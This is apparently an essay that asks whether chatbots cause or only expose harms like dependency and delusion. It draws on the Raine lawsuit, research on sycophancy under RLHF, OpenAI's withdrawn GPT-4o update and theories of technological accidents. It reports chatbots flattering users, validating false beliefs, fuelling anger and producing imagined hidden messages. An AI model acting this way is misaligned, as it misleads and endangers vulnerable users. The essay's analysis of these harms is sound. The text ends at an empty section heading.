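# Failures created, and failures only revealed, by deploying chatbots

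## What it means for a chatbot to create a failure

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that holds an open-ended dialogue with a person. Widely used chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some users have come to harm by becoming dependent on a chatbot's company, developing delusions over weeks of conversation, or acting on advice they should have checked. In each case, one can ask whether the chatbot caused the harm or exposed harm that was already there.

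Courts are now hearing arguments both that a chatbot caused a failure and that it did not. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. As Fortune (2025) reported, they blamed GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its inclination to agree with the user, and called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI answered that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits, announced by eight US state attorneys general on October 14, 2026, that cite the models' flattery and mimicry of emotion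 as evidence that OpenAI set out to build dependency.

Both sides in the Raine case could have their facts right, because a boy can be at risk for years and a product can still change the outcome. Settling whether it did requires knowing what would have happened without the chatbot, and nobody can observe that for a single person.

### How a chatbot comes to agree with its user

A language model writes a reply one fragment of text at a time, computing which fragment is likely to follow everything before it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes the input for each turn of a chat as the whole conversation so far plus the user's new message. The reply then becomes part of the next input. If a user voices a suspicion about a neighbor and the chatbot calls it plausible, the model computes its later replies from text that includes both the suspicion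 and the endorsement. According to an Anthropic tutorial, when a long chat nears the limit of what the model can take in, the app has the model write a summary, which replaces the earlier conversation.

Memory carries material from one conversation into others, so a new conversation may draw on earlier ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has asked ChatGPT to remember from information that ChatGPT draws out of past chats. OpenAI says that since April 2025, ChatGPT has also compiled memories in the background without being asked.

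Products built on this technology differ in purpose. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude for answers, drafts and code. A companion app such as Replika offers a character with a name and a personality as a friend or partner, so its customers come partly for attachment. In practice, these uses overlap. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier.

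Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so makes its replies less accurate or harms the user's interests. Some of it comes from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare pairs of replies, a second program (the reward model) learns from their choices to score any reply, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. If the raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to score those replies higher.

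Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a leaning grows. In their idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training pressure, then rescales the results to add up to one. In a hypothetical case, a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief half the time, every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and β is 1. Training raises the odds of agreement from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model agrees 73% of the time. With the same scores and β, a model that began by agreeing 1% of the time would reach only about 2.7%. Training amplifies a bias already in the scores, which Shapira and colleagues trace to the raters, who may prefer a reply that feels supportive or may share the user's misconception.

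They also measured how common the bias is. They took factual questions that included a user's error, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they selected the highest-scoring of several candidate replies, adding candidates increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. Approval training therefore favored correction more often than not, at least on questions with a known answer, which frightened or grieving users seldom ask.

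On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had also seen stored memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

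### Three failures

Emotional dependency means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company in a way that displaces other relationships or causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. In an invented example, a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, stops returning his sister's calls, and panics when the service goes down for a night.

Over-reliance means accepting more of a chatbot's output or help than its reliability or the user's interests warrant. For example, a bookkeeper might copy a chatbot's tax figures into a client's return without checking them, and after a year no longer be able to do the calculation herself.

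Clinicians are beginning to screen for dependence on chatbots. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California San Francisco, describes a draft questionnaire that covers "relational dependence" (whether the patient prefers the chatbot to family or friends), "functional dependence" (whether the patient can still complete tasks without it), and how often the patient believes AI over a human expert. Sarma does not think any one of these signs is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be concerning.

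An AI-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that arises or grows during chatbot use. "Fixed" has a clinical meaning here. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the standard American diagnostic manual, which describes delusions as beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". For example, a student might ask a chatbot about a pattern in bus numbers and, after a month of conversations, be certain that the city is sending her instructions, no matter what her friends show her.

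The word "associated" in "AI-associated delusions" leaves open whether the chatbot caused them. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "AI-associated psychosis" for symptoms that begin or worsen during a period of chatbot use, and stresses that it is not an established diagnosis. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, of which delusions are one symptom. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines AI-associated delusions more narrowly, as beliefs that the user and chatbot have actively built together. That definition suits a study of mechanisms, but using it here would assume that the chatbot contributed to the delusion, which is part of what is in dispute.

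### Four answers

The question of whether a chatbot "created" one of these failures combines several questions. It is useful to distinguish four answers, each with its own test.

| Answer | Meaning | Question that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| New in kind | Nobody can describe the failure without mentioning the chatbot | Take the chatbot out of the description: is there still a failure to describe? |
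| New in occurrence | The harm is of a familiar kind, but this person would not have suffered it without the chatbot | Without the chatbot, would this person have escaped the harm? |
| Amplified | The harm was already under way, and the chatbot made it worse or longer | Without the chatbot, would the harm have been milder or shorter? |
| Revealed | The harm or defect existed anyway, or would have come about by another route, and chatbot use made it visible | Without the chatbot, would the same thing have been there, only harder to see? |

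Whether a failure is new in kind depends on how it is described, while the other answers depend on what would have happened without the chatbot, so a single case can fall under two of them. For example, a man may believe that a conscious being inside his chatbot has chosen him. That belief can't be stated without mentioning the chatbot, so the failure is new in kind. But without the chatbot, he might have developed an equally severe delusion about a radio presenter in the same month. In that case, he would have become ill anyway, and the chatbot supplied the subject of his delusion.

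Psychiatrists have long recorded delusions about radio, television and satellites. Augustin and colleagues suggest a possible shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that a person constructs through sustained interaction with it. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can reply to the user. In one case reported in the press, a man asked a chatbot to scan a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it produced some. Some clinicians compare the process to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share, which may be the nearest precedent. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on, and they leave open whether the mechanism is new or a stronger form of an old one.

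Telling "new in occurrence" from "revealed" is harder, because the two can look identical in a clinic. Sarma has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause, and heavy chatbot use could be the same. Alternatively, the episode may have been coming anyway, and the chatbot made it worse or brought it forward. If a chatbot brings an episode forward from November to March, it adds a case to the count for the first half of the year but none to the count for the whole year, so any figure for created harm needs a stated period.

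Flathers and colleagues use clinical terms that overlap with the ones here, and Augustin and colleagues adopt them. The chatbot is a "catalyst" when new symptoms emerge in a previously healthy person and an "amplifier" when it worsens existing ones. A catalyst case is a good candidate for newness in occurrence but doesn't establish it, because symptoms that began during chatbot use might have begun at the same time without it.

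"Without the chatbot" is ambiguous. It can mean with no chatbot at all, in which case the person might have talked to a friend, read an internet forum or done nothing. It can also mean with the same chatbot running a less sycophantic model. The Raines' complaint about design choices depends largely on comparing the product with a different design, and a product can do worse than that alternative even if chatbots on the whole do more good than harm.

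### In the user, in the model, or between them

OpenAI's defense in the Raine case places the weakness in the user. With the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the defect was in the model. A tester could have shown it without any vulnerable person present, by typing in a bad idea and reading the reply, so deployment revealed the defect. Deployment could still have created the effects that the defect then had on people, which is a separate question.

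Some harms come from neither the chatbot's replies nor the user's condition alone. A colleague of Sarma's treats a woman with health anxiety who describes an ache to ChatGPT and gets a sensible answer, that it sounds normal but she should call a doctor if certain serious symptoms appear. She asks the same thing 20 times a day. She was already anxious, and nobody reviewing a single reply would find fault with it, but the repetition, which a person answering her would have noticed, is reinforcing and could make her anxiety worse.

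A standard psychiatric model for such combinations is the stress-vulnerability model of 1977, in which psychosis emerges when a predisposed person meets stress beyond their capacity to adapt. Hudon and Stip apply it to chatbots in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*. They treat the chatbot as a new stressor, available around the clock, that may also deprive the user of sleep and of the company of people who would disagree. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with sycophancy and with hallucination, a model's production of false statements. These are proposals, and Hudon and Stip explicitly make no causal claim. If they are right, though, it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages. When a harm requires both the vulnerability and the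 chatbot, removing either one prevents it, so proof of an earlier vulnerability does not rule out the chatbot as a cause.

It remains unclear whether a chatbot can produce psychosis in someone with no prior vulnerability. Sarma thinks it unlikely, and Kahlon and colleagues report the question as open. They also note that psychiatric appointments are expensive and can take weeks to get, so some patients turn to chatbots. In these cases, chatbot use reveals a problem with access to care that it did not create.

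### A million users

The numbers in this example are invented. Of a million people who use chatbots, 100 would develop delusions within a year whether or not chatbots existed, and 40 of them talk to a chatbot about the delusion as it develops. Another 20 people develop delusions only because of a chatbot, bringing the total to 120.

A psychiatrist who collects every case that involves a chatbot will find 60, of which 20 are excess, meaning people who would otherwise have stayed well. If chatbots had caused no cases, the psychiatrist would still have found 40, each with a disturbing transcript. If talking to chatbots became so common that all 100 unavoidable cases involved one, the collection would grow to 120 while the excess stayed at 20.

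Now suppose that among the 40, the chatbot prolonged 25 episodes and made no difference to 15. The 60 cases then consist of 20 that are new, 25 amplified and 15 revealed. A count of everyone who falls ill would rise from 100 to 120 but wouldn't show the amplification, because those 25 people develop delusions either way. Sorting real cases like this requires judging what would have happened without the chatbot. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, for instance, classed 64% of their 28 cases as amplified, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

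Case reports show that the 60 exist and what happened to them, but they cannot isolate the 20. Augustin and colleagues note that no reported case has established causation and that nobody knows how many intensive users come to no harm. Conversation logs can show whether a belief came before or after the chatbot endorsed it, which helps to tell amplified cases from revealed ones, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Health records for the whole population could in principle show the rise from 100 to 120, but a yearly count of about 100 varies by 10 or so through chance alone, so a rise of 20 would barely stand out.

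A randomized trial provides the missing comparison by assigning some people to use a chatbot and others not to. At these rates, a trial could not realistically detect an effect on delusions, because with 1,000 people in each group, researchers should expect 0.12 cases among the users and 0.10 among the rest. Trials are better suited to more common outcomes, such as loneliness or misplaced confidence in an answer. Tests with simulated users, in which a script or another model plays the person, can isolate a defect in one chatbot by giving two chatbots the same troubled conversation, but they can't measure whether a chatbot makes people ill. Mathematical models can show that a loop of mutual agreement could produce the 20 cases, but they can't establish that the loop actually caused them.

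Whether a chatbot has created a new kind of failure does not depend on any of these counts. Twenty extra cases of a familiar delusion would be a serious harm without being a new kind of failure, but a single case of an unprecedented sort would be enough. Judging whether a failure is new in this sense requires comparing it with the failures that came with older technologies, which sociologists of accidents have studied for decades.

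## Sociological accounts of accidents that come with a technology

In his 1986 essay *The Museum of Accidents*, the French theorist Paul Virilio wrote, "To innovate the vessel was already to innovate the shipwreck." He paired the locomotive with the derailment, the airplane with the crash and electricity with electrocution, and argued that each period's machines bring their own "specialized accidents". He thought that science museums hid this, and he wanted one that exhibited the failures. He valued simulators for a similar reason, because they reveal an accident before anyone is exposed to it.

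Virilio's claim that inventing the ship also invented the shipwreck concerns kinds of accident. People drowned before ships existed, but a shipwreck is new in kind, in the terms used here, because nobody can describe one without mentioning a ship. The claim is therefore nearly true by definition, and it leaves open how much harm to expect. A well-built ferry and a leaking one both make shipwreck possible, and Virilio offers no way to tell which will sink sooner, or why.

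In *Speed and Violence*, the sociologist Mark Featherstone remarks that Virilio's account seems to offer no causal origin, because each technology grows out of earlier accidents and each accident out of a technology. Featherstone argues that the theory can still be grounded in the moral position of the accident's victim, but this does not explain why one machine fails more often than another. Virilio does credit accidents with driving improvement, as when railway engineers responded to collisions by devising the block system, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. In a later essay also called *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio (2006) comes closer to naming a cause when he blames speed. He warns of an "integral accident", in which disasters set one another off across the planet, but gives no threshold or probability.

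Virilio's view implies that chatbots can produce failures that nothing else can. An example would be a man who believes that a conscious being inside his chatbot has chosen him. One such case is enough to confirm this view, however many users are unharmed, so the view can't show whether chatbots are dangerous.

### Railway spine

The derailment was plainly a new kind of accident, but its effects on passengers were less clear, and Victorian doctors and courts argued about them for decades. Lenny Grant recounts this history in *The rise and fall of railway spine*.

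By 1864, British railways were killing 36 people and injuring 700 a year. Some passengers walked away from a collision apparently unhurt and fell ill days or weeks later. They slept badly, dreamed of collisions, trembled or lost their memory, and some became paralyzed. Charles Dickens survived a crash in 1865 and dreaded trains afterwards. The law made railway companies responsible for passengers' safety, so people with no visible wound sued, and the courts asked surgeons whether they were really injured.

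Frederic Skey, a London surgeon, was skeptical. In an 1857 lecture he described a man who claimed compensation for concussion of the brain and spine after a baggage cart hit him, but later went snipe shooting and rowed in rough seas. The man won £2,000 despite Skey's testimony.

John Eric Erichsen, another London surgeon, argued in 1866 that the jolt had damaged the spinal cord in ways nobody could see, much as a hammer blow can knock the magnetism out of a magnet. He also denied that the condition was new, tracing it back to a French officer whose carriage fell down an embankment in 1766 and who declined over four years and died.

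Herbert Page, a railway company's surgeon, replied in 1885 that fear alone could produce the symptoms. He described a railway employee who was in a state of collapse because he thought a train had run over his foot, when the wheel had only taken off the heel of his boot.

Skey suspected that the railways had revealed a willingness to lie for money. Erichsen and Page both thought the suffering was real and that the accident had caused it, which makes it new in occurrence. They disagreed only about how the accident caused it. In 1895 the American neurologist Francis Dercum reported two autopsies that found no clear damage to the brain or spinal cord. Although two autopsies are limited evidence, they counted against Erichsen's invisible lesions, but not against the view that collisions made people ill. Evidence against one proposed mechanism of chatbot harm, such as flattery, would likewise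 leave open whether chatbots cause harm in some other way.

By the early twentieth century the diagnosis of railway spine had largely disappeared, although trains still crashed. Doctors had turned to shell shock, and again disagreed about whether the cause was damaged tissue or a psychological process. Grant concludes that railway spine was "constructed as much as discovered", through negotiation among passengers, physicians, companies and courts. The number of people with a diagnosis can therefore rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the number of people hurt. Liability law was one of those reasons for railway spine, and it may become one for chatbots now that families and states are suing.

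The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking described another way a diagnosis can change what it describes. In "Making Up People" (1986) and later work, he argued that people, unlike rocks, react to being classified. Someone who learns of a label may come to see their past through it and act differently. Doctors then observe the changed behavior and revise the label. Hacking called this a looping effect.

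Ian Hacking's book *Mad Travelers* (1998) follows Albert Dadas, a gas fitter from Bordeaux who walked compulsively, once as far as Moscow, and often could not remember the journey. After a doctor published the case in 1887, physicians elsewhere in France began to find compulsive travelers, but the diagnosis faded within a generation or so. Hacking thought that Dadas was not pretending, and that distress took this form in a place and time where doctors had a name for it and the authorities were looking out for vagrants.

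The label "AI psychosis" could work in the same way. A frightened user who has read about it may mention the chatbot first. A psychiatrist may start asking about chatbots and find chatbot use in the histories of patients who would have been ill anyway. Later patients may describe their experiences in terms borrowed from earlier cases. Reported cases would then increase and become more alike even if no more people were falling ill. Looping could also shape or worsen a real illness. Records made before the label became widely known are the best protection against confusing this effect with a change in reporting.

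### Small faults at Three Mile Island

Neither Virilio nor the Victorian surgeons explained why some technologies have more accidents than others. The American sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a reason in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. In some systems, he argued, small failures combine in ways that nobody can anticipate, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. He called the result a "normal accident" because such accidents are bound to happen in these systems, however rarely.

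His theory rests on two properties of a system. It is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that are unexpected and hard to see. It is tightly coupled when a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others and leaves little time or room to intervene. Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had both properties.

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure then rose in the pipes that cooled the reactor, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but the control room's instruments showed it as closed. Perrow explains that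 the indicator registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

Emergency pumps had started to feed the steam generators, but workers had closed the valves on that line for a test a few days earlier and forgotten to reopen them. According to Dave Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), tags hanging on the control panel hid the lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and the operators took about eight minutes to discover the problem.

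Meanwhile some 700 gallons of cooling water a minute were escaping through the stuck relief valve. No instrument measured the water level around the reactor's core, so the operators went by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The open valve made that reading misleadingly high. Their training had stressed that the pressurizer must never fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed.

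The operators had other clues. After 25, 40 and 80 minutes, an operator noticed that the pipe beyond the relief valve was too hot. Each time, the crew thought the heat came from the valve's brief opening at the start. When sensors above the core went off their scale, the crew assumed the sensors had failed. After 139 minutes, an operator arriving for the day shift stopped the leak by closing another valve in the same pipe, but more than half of the core melted.

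In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures behind the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

A normal accident in chatbots would arise from the interaction of features that do little harm separately. Possible examples are long-term memory, an agreeable manner and availability at all hours. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update fits this pattern, since the company blamed several changes in combination.

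### How tightly a conversation is coupled

Perrow's entry lists the features of tightly coupled systems. Their processes cannot be delayed and must run in a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. Resources have little slack, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers built in. Three Mile Island clearly fits this description, since its steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes.

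A conversation between one person and a chatbot is mostly not tightly coupled. The user can close the app for a week without causing a failure, change the subject, start a new chat, or ask a sister instead. If she says the user's idea makes no sense, she acts as a buffer that no engineer had to design.

Perrow's signs of complexity include feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding. In a chat, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. The model receives only what the user types, and its developers can rarely explain exactly why it produced a particular sentence. An ordinary chat therefore belongs in the same category as universities, which Perrow classes as complex but loosely coupled. On his theory, such a system should often produce surprises, but they should seldom get out of control.

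But much of this slack comes from the user's life, and it can run out. Someone who has stopped sleeping, stopped seeing friends and given up other sources of advice has lost the delays, buffers and alternatives, leaving only the developer's safeguards. A loosely coupled conversation may therefore become much more tightly coupled within months. Perrow's chart doesn't capture this change because it classifies whole technologies, not each user's circumstances. If the idea is right, runaway conversations should be concentrated among isolated people. That pattern alone would not confirm it, because isolation can also make people ill without a chatbot.

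The company's side is more tightly coupled, because a single update can change the replies every user receives. Even so, OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing the GPT-4o update, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had about two hours.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy applied Perrow's chart to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), an essay they submitted two months before ChatGPT appeared. They classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products passed one model's output to another. They expected the coupling to tighten as companies connected models to each other and to other services, and companies have since made many such connections.

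They also added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's pair of properties. Few organizations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can obtain an AI model, so the places where something can go wrong are spread across the world. Incompleteness means that a model is accurate only up to a certain level and may do badly in conditions unlike its training. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked 80% of the time.

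Their examples from conversational AI involve Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Children asked it for a song and got pornography, or ordered toys without their parents' knowledge. The speech recognition software was coupled to outside apps and a credit card, with nothing to catch a mistake. Similarly, for a language model that controls a car, Bianchi and colleagues recommend a screen asking the user to confirm each action, which would loosen the coupling.

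In all of these examples, the coupling is between pieces of software. Delusion and dependency can develop through text alone, and for these harms availability probably matters more than coupling. If some pattern of replies seriously harms one user in a million, a product with 500 million users will produce about 500 cases. The Raines were blaming a chatbot for their son's death less than three years after Bianchi and colleagues wrote that they did not expect fatal risks from AI any time soon.

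### Warnings that nobody acted on

Three Mile Island had more precedent than the term "normal accident" suggests. On September 24, 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water when they saw the pressurizer filling. Their reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged.

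In Perrow's own account, an engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, investigated and wrote a memo proposing to warn every plant with similar equipment. The memo moved slowly through the company. When a colleague eventually asked a manager about it at the water cooler, the answer was so vague that he could not tell which danger the manager was dismissing. An engineer at another utility had separately described how such an accident would unfold, and Babcock & Wilcox received that report eleven months before Three Mile Island.

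The British sociologist Barry Turner developed a theory of disasters by examining the public inquiries into three of them. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) reports that their common causes included rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and decoy problems that distracted attention. *Barry Turner*, a later appreciation of his work, quotes his description of an "incubation stage", in which faults accumulate unnoticed until an event sets off the disaster. Afterwards an inquiry makes recommendations, and the organization absorbs the problem in a form it can recognize. Turner called these disasters failures of foresight, which someone could in principle have prevented.

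In Turner's cases, people overlook the danger. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people can also examine a danger, record it and talk themselves into accepting it. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. After each instance, engineers and managers redefined the damage as an acceptable risk, according to a book excerpt from the University of Chicago Press. They also made repairs, and *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that these seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Engineers and managers used each decision as the standard for the next, so the limit of what was acceptable moved without anyone deciding to move it. Vaughan named this the normalization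 of deviance.

If these theories apply to chatbots, the evidence would be in the developer's files rather than in the conversation. A failure of foresight would leave complaints from users or outside experts that never reached anyone with the power to act. Normalization would leave a series of reviews, each approving slightly more of something the company had once considered a defect. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but a single launch can't establish Vaughan's pattern, which requires repetition.

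Perrow answers that warnings look clear only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable way to analyze them. The manager who neglected the memo had other matters that seemed more urgent. Some of the company's experts also feared that leaving the emergency water on would be dangerous. Their fear was reasonable. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the water running, but within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, so the company changed them back to something closer to the old ones.

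It is fair to call something a foresight failure only if a warning about it stood out at the time from the many that came to nothing. Whether any warning about chatbots did depends on what people wrote before the products came out.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

The British sociologist John Downer thinks that some accidents happen without either a warning that anyone could have recognized or an unlucky combination of faults. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the example of a Boeing 737 that left Hilo, Hawaii, on April 28, 1988. At 24,000 feet, an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore off, leaving first-class passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. The pilots landed at a nearby airport. The only person who died was a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing.

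Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a tear. Its engineers divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps along their edges. If a crack reached a strap, it would change direction, and a single flap would open and release the cabin pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, because the engineers expected the worst tear to come from a broken engine blade. To test the design, they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as planned.

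They also tested for metal fatigue, the gradual weakening of metal under repeated stress. A cabin is pressurized on nearly every flight, so they pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended lifetime. No major cracks appeared.

That half-fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was built in 1969 and had spent years making short hops through warm, salty air. Salt water crept in through flaws in the bonding between its metal sheets. Corrosion forced the sheets apart and strained the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around the rivet holes. Engineers knew that such cracks occurred but believed that none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections. No single crack needed to grow that far, because the cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop.

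Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technological assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to believe it. More testing might not have helped, because engineers decide what to include in a test based on the same beliefs that guided the design. Boeing's engineers thought the number of pressurizations determined fatigue, so they reproduced the pressurizations and left out the salt.

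*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) adds an example from biology. A company altered a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. According to Elaine Ingham, who led a later study, the US Environmental Protection Agency's first tests used sterile soil. Her team added the bacterium to soil with its normal microbes, and the wheat growing there died within two weeks. A test in sterile soil could not have revealed a danger that came from the bacterium's effect on other microbes. Scientists still dispute how near the agency came to allowing field trials, and Ingham withdrew her claim that it had approved them.

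Downer's 2010 paper sets out five contrasts between normal and epistemic accidents:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No, because too many combinations of small faults are possible | No, because the mistaken belief looks like knowledge |
| Where is it more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
| Will it happen again in the same form? | Unlikely | Likely |
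| Does it overturn design assumptions? | Rarely, since everyone knew that valves stick | Yes |
| Can engineers learn from it? | Little | A great deal |

Large language models are innovative, so on Downer's theory we should expect epistemic accidents from them. Several assumptions behind chatbots could fail as the 40-inch limit did. One is that a reply people approve of is good for them, which is reasonable for recipes and computer code. Another is that a conversation is safe if every reply in it is safe. The woman who asked ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day is a small counterexample to the second, since each answer she received was reasonable. A developer who held that assumption would test replies one at a time, and the tests would appear to confirm it.

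Whether an accident counts as epistemic depends on what it was reasonable to believe, and people disagree about that. The official investigators of the Aloha accident faulted the airline's maintenance, which points toward a failure of foresight, but the airline protested that it had met every requirement. Downer suggests that Challenger may have been partly an epistemic accident, because complex machines never perform exactly as predicted and the engineers could not have known in advance which deviation would matter. Vaughan takes a similar view of the engineers' position in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, saying that no test could really simulate all the forces on the shuttle and that the engineers learned by doing.

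### What should happen next

The most useful difference between the theories is in what they predict after the first accident. If chatbot harms are normal accidents, the next serious case should look unlike the last because a different combination of small faults will have caused it, and fixing the last combination would do little to prevent it.

If the harms are epistemic accidents, the same failure should recur, including in other companies' products that rely on the same assumption. It should become rarer once developers abandon that assumption. In 1954, two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within four months because stress concentrated at the corners of their square windows and cracked the surrounding metal. Investigators found the cause only after the second crash, and designers have used oval windows ever since.

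Foresight failures also recur, but they follow warnings and continue as long as the organization has reasons to ignore those warnings. Perrow mentions the DC-10 airliner, whose cargo doors blew open three times despite repeated warnings, the third time killing everyone on a fully loaded plane.

Recurrence can count against a normal accident, but it can't distinguish an epistemic accident from a foresight failure. That requires knowing whether the harm came before or after there was evidence of the danger. Downer points out that if regulators went on ignoring soil microbes after the study of the altered bacterium, any later catastrophe would not be an epistemic accident. By the same reasoning, the same harm could be an epistemic accident for a chatbot's first users and a foresight failure for people who start using it two years later.

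Whether an accident counts as a recurrence also depends partly on how it is described. Downer writes that the exact circumstances of Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years. But described more broadly, as a stuck valve and operators who cut the water, the same accident had happened in Ohio 18 months earlier. Reports of AI-associated delusions raise the same difficulty. The cases look like one repeated failure when they are all summarized as long conversations with an agreeable chatbot, but each may look different when the patient's history is considered.

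Harms that chatbots merely reveal would recur too, since people would go on falling ill at the usual rate. They differ from harms that chatbots create in how a change to the product affects them. Making the model less sycophantic might improve the transcripts, but it should not change how many people become ill.

### The charge of determinism

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Downer quotes, called Perrow's theory "an unashamedly technological determinist argument". Technological determinism is the view that a technology itself determines its effects, whatever people choose to do with it. The charge applies even better to Virilio, who held that inventing the ship also meant inventing the shipwreck. This matters because an inevitable accident seems to be nobody's fault, a conclusion that a company facing a lawsuit would welcome.

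Perrow drew the opposite conclusion. He held that people decide to build dangerous systems and could abandon or redesign them, and he noted that air traffic control had become safer partly because fixed routes and separation rules had loosened its coupling. He also considered most accidents preventable and blamed many on pressure to produce more and faster. Later he became somewhat more hopeful. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed without bringing others down, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Operators and even customers sometimes get around a failure in ways no engineer had planned.

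Perrow was suspicious of investigations that stop at the person nearest the accident, because blaming the operators implies that the system needs only better operators. Babcock & Wilcox said after Three Mile Island that the operators had failed to follow correct procedures, though they had done what they were trained to do. In its defense in the Raine case, OpenAI also looks for the cause on the user's side. It may be right, but it has a stake in the answer, as the railway companies did when their surgeons testified. Perrow added that nobody investigates the plants where the same conditions existed and no accident followed. Similarly, hardly anyone has studied the heavy chatbot users who come to no harm.

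The determinist reading of chatbots is weakest where companies have made different design choices. Nothing about a language model requires its developer to reward it for thumbs-up clicks, switch on memory by default or give it the personality of a girlfriend. If dependency is common with some products and rare with others that similar people use for similar purposes, the design is responsible and developers can change it. Similar rates of dependency across different designs would make Virilio's comparison with the shipwreck look much stronger.

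## Mathematical and psychological models of the conversational feedback loop

If design choices matter, changing how a chatbot replies should change what its users come to believe. A skeptic can answer that this only affects people who were already unwell. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability comes first and leads people to use chatbots intensively. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor says that AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. If vulnerability alone explained these cases, the same people would fall ill whatever the chatbot replied.

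A mathematical model can test whether a user needs a prior weakness to become deluded, because the modeler decides which weaknesses the simulated user has. If a simulated user with no weakness still becomes deluded, a prior weakness is not necessary.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

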